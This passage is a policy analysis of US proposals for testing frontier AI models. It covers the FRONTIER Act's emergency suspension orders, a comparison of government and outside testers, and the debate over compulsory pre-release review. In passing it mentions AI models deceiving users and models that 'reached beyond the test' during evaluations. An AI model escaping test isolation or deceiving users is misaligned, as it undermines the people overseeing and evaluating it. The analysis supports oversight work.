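Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks doing without such auditors would be riskier than relying on them. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, had a different objection to the June draft. He said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that without federal workers to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper". His point also applies to the FRONTIER Act, because someone in government has to be able to tell a good audit report from a bad one.

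According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite of the bill would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could also order the suspension or restriction of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover the model's development, release or internal use by a company, or it could apply only to certain users or purposes. An auditor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

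A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, so the two orders together could stop a model for about four and a half months. The secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

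Gottheimer's bill makes developers wait for a government review before release, so it is better at catching unknown dangers. An emergency order interferes much less with ordinary releases, but it requires the secretary to prove a danger, which is impossible if nobody has measured it. The bill that authorizes these orders requires the department to apply any relevant test methods the secretary has published before it makes a finding. Methods published by the center might well qualify, which would give its technical guidance legal weight even though the bill never mentions the center.

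Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is a narrower proposal. It would require certain companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Comparing the possible testers

Gottheimer supports government review, arguing that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. This fairly describes most private evaluators, but some bodies outside the NSA and the center have both.

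| Tester | Clearances | Independence | Access to unreleased models | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The center | Agreements allow classified tests | Needs developers' consent; answers to political appointees | Agreements with five developers | About two evaluations a month |
| NSA | Yes | Independent of developers, but has its own use for hacking tools | Voluntary now; a legal right under Gottheimer's bill | Strong on hacking |
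| Licensed private auditors | Would vary | Hired by the company, licensed by the government | A legal right under the FRONTIER Act | None licensed yet |
| Federally funded research centers | Yes | No money from developers; dependent on their federal sponsor | None of their own | Existing staff and secure buildings |
| National laboratories | Yes, including for nuclear data | Paid by the Energy Department | Through joint tests | Strong on weapons |
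| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Unclassified data only | Neutral host | Whatever developers volunteer | Three tests and one model at launch |
| Private evaluators | Generally lacking, according to Gottheimer | Depends on who pays and who grants access | Potentially the best, with employee-like access | Limited |

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department name some federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors under Trump's June order. A university or nonprofit runs each of these centers, mainly for one government agency, under a long-term agreement. Liu objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody with technical knowledge can catch a mistake.

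Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved and have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services that outside assessors have checked. Liu admits another step would add time and cost but thinks the existing contracts keep both manageable.

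These research centers are the best answer to the clearance problem, and they would help with repeated testing, since a second team could rerun a test that gave a borderline result. They would add less independence than Liu suggests. They rely on the Defense Department for money rather than on OpenAI, and the NSA is part of that department. A center that keeps contradicting the NSA might worry about its next contract. A sponsor outside the Pentagon would reduce that worry.

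The Energy Department's national laboratories are the obvious choice to test for nuclear risks, because they hold the restricted data needed to judge a model's answers. Ten of them joined the center's TRAINS taskforce in 2024. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given the laboratories more to do. The Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation would have set up testbeds where public and private laboratories evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop. The testbeds would have been used to examine models' capabilities and weaknesses, and the draft also called for a hackathon in which the public could test the models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The laboratories know less about why a model deceives its users, so they are better suited to weapons tests than to doing all the testing.

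In late July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a second testing program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in which anyone can submit a model for testing on data its developer has never seen. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the program. Researchers contribute a private dataset and a task, and NIST tests the submitted models on them. Because the data stay with NIST, a developer can't train a model on the answers.

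The program is no substitute for the center. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the program's first tasks concern images used to control quantum devices, the interpretation of variations in human genes, and the recognition of events relevant to public safety. None of them tests for a dangerous capability. The NIST (2026) road map describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and sets a goal of hundreds of tests. Even the finished program would handle only unclassified data.

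The center could copy the publication rule. NIST posts results for all submitted systems with the names of the submitting organizations and, according to the road map, will include measures of uncertainty. A company accepts this rule when it enters, so it can't keep a bad score private after seeing it. The center could ask developers to agree in advance to the release of a score, even though it couldn't publish instructions for a weapon.

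Private evaluators are useful for a different reason, which is that they can work inside a company and follow a model for months, even before anyone plans to release it. This puts them in the best position to notice an internal incident like the one in July. But they need the company's permission to stay, and the September pledges give them no duty to warn the government.

### The argument over compulsion

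Supporters of making testing a legal requirement worry first that companies will refuse it. There has been little direct evidence of refusal since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in when the center renegotiated their agreements, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. But refusals could have gone unreported, because neither the companies nor the center would have to announce one, and Meta has no announced agreement.

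There is better evidence of selective access. In 2024 OpenAI gave testers a less finished version of o1 than the one it released to the public, and it left the government's results out of its safety report. In 2026 Anthropic gave the UK institute no access to Mythos 5.1, reportedly because the White House wanted American testers to go first. The Mythos case can also be used to argue against mandatory testing, because a government that can compel access can also decide who else gets it.

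Competition strengthens the case for mandatory testing. If one company holds a model back for 30 days of testing and its rival doesn't, the first company loses a month of sales. Each company then does better by testing less, even if both would accept the delay as long as the other did too. A legal duty removes that disadvantage, which may be one reason Amodei asked for one.

Delay is the main drawback. If a leading model stays ahead for six months, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time. The center estimated in 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed American models by about four months in hacking, so a 60-day hold could halve that lead among publicly available models. But developers can keep working on the next model during a review, so a fixed delay would make every release two months later without making releases less frequent. Testing that starts before the planned launch date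 may add no delay.

Delay can also harm security, because defenders would wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in their software. That harm would be much smaller if defenders could get the model during the review.

The government has shown that it can delay models without a testing law. Its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit its rollout of GPT-5.6. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and Legion LegalTech sued. Lau and colleagues report that when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". Many companies might prefer a law with deadlines and a hearing to this kind of pressure. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it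 might not stop them from using export controls on other national security grounds.

Opponents of mandatory testing also fear leaks. Gottheimer's bill would give the government details about training and deployment plans that competitors and foreign spies would like to have. No public report describes such a leak from the center's tests, though officials might keep one secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all reported in 2026 that models had reached beyond the test, a better documented danger than leaks. Requiring more tests by more organizations would create more chances for such incidents, so any law that adds testers should also set rules for isolating the models they test.

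Mandatory testing could make companies less candid, and this drawback is the hardest to measure. In 2025, Anthropic gave testers its internal documents and several versions of its safeguards, though no law required it, and this helped them find weaknesses faster. If a finding could block a launch, the company's lawyers would have more say over what testers see, and engineers might stop volunteering their doubts about a model.

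The United States has one precedent for combining mandatory reporting with voluntary cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in August 2024, Biden's order still required developers of the largest models to report their own safety tests. That requirement evidently didn't deter them. This is limited evidence, because the order neither required developers to hand over their models nor let the government block them.

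The power to block a release therefore threatens candor more than a duty to give access does. A law could require developers to submit a model for a fixed period before release, and let only a different official block the release, after proving the danger. This would address companies that refuse to submit a model or send it two days before launch. But it would give up the main advantage of Gottheimer's bill, that a developer couldn't simply ignore the testers' findings.
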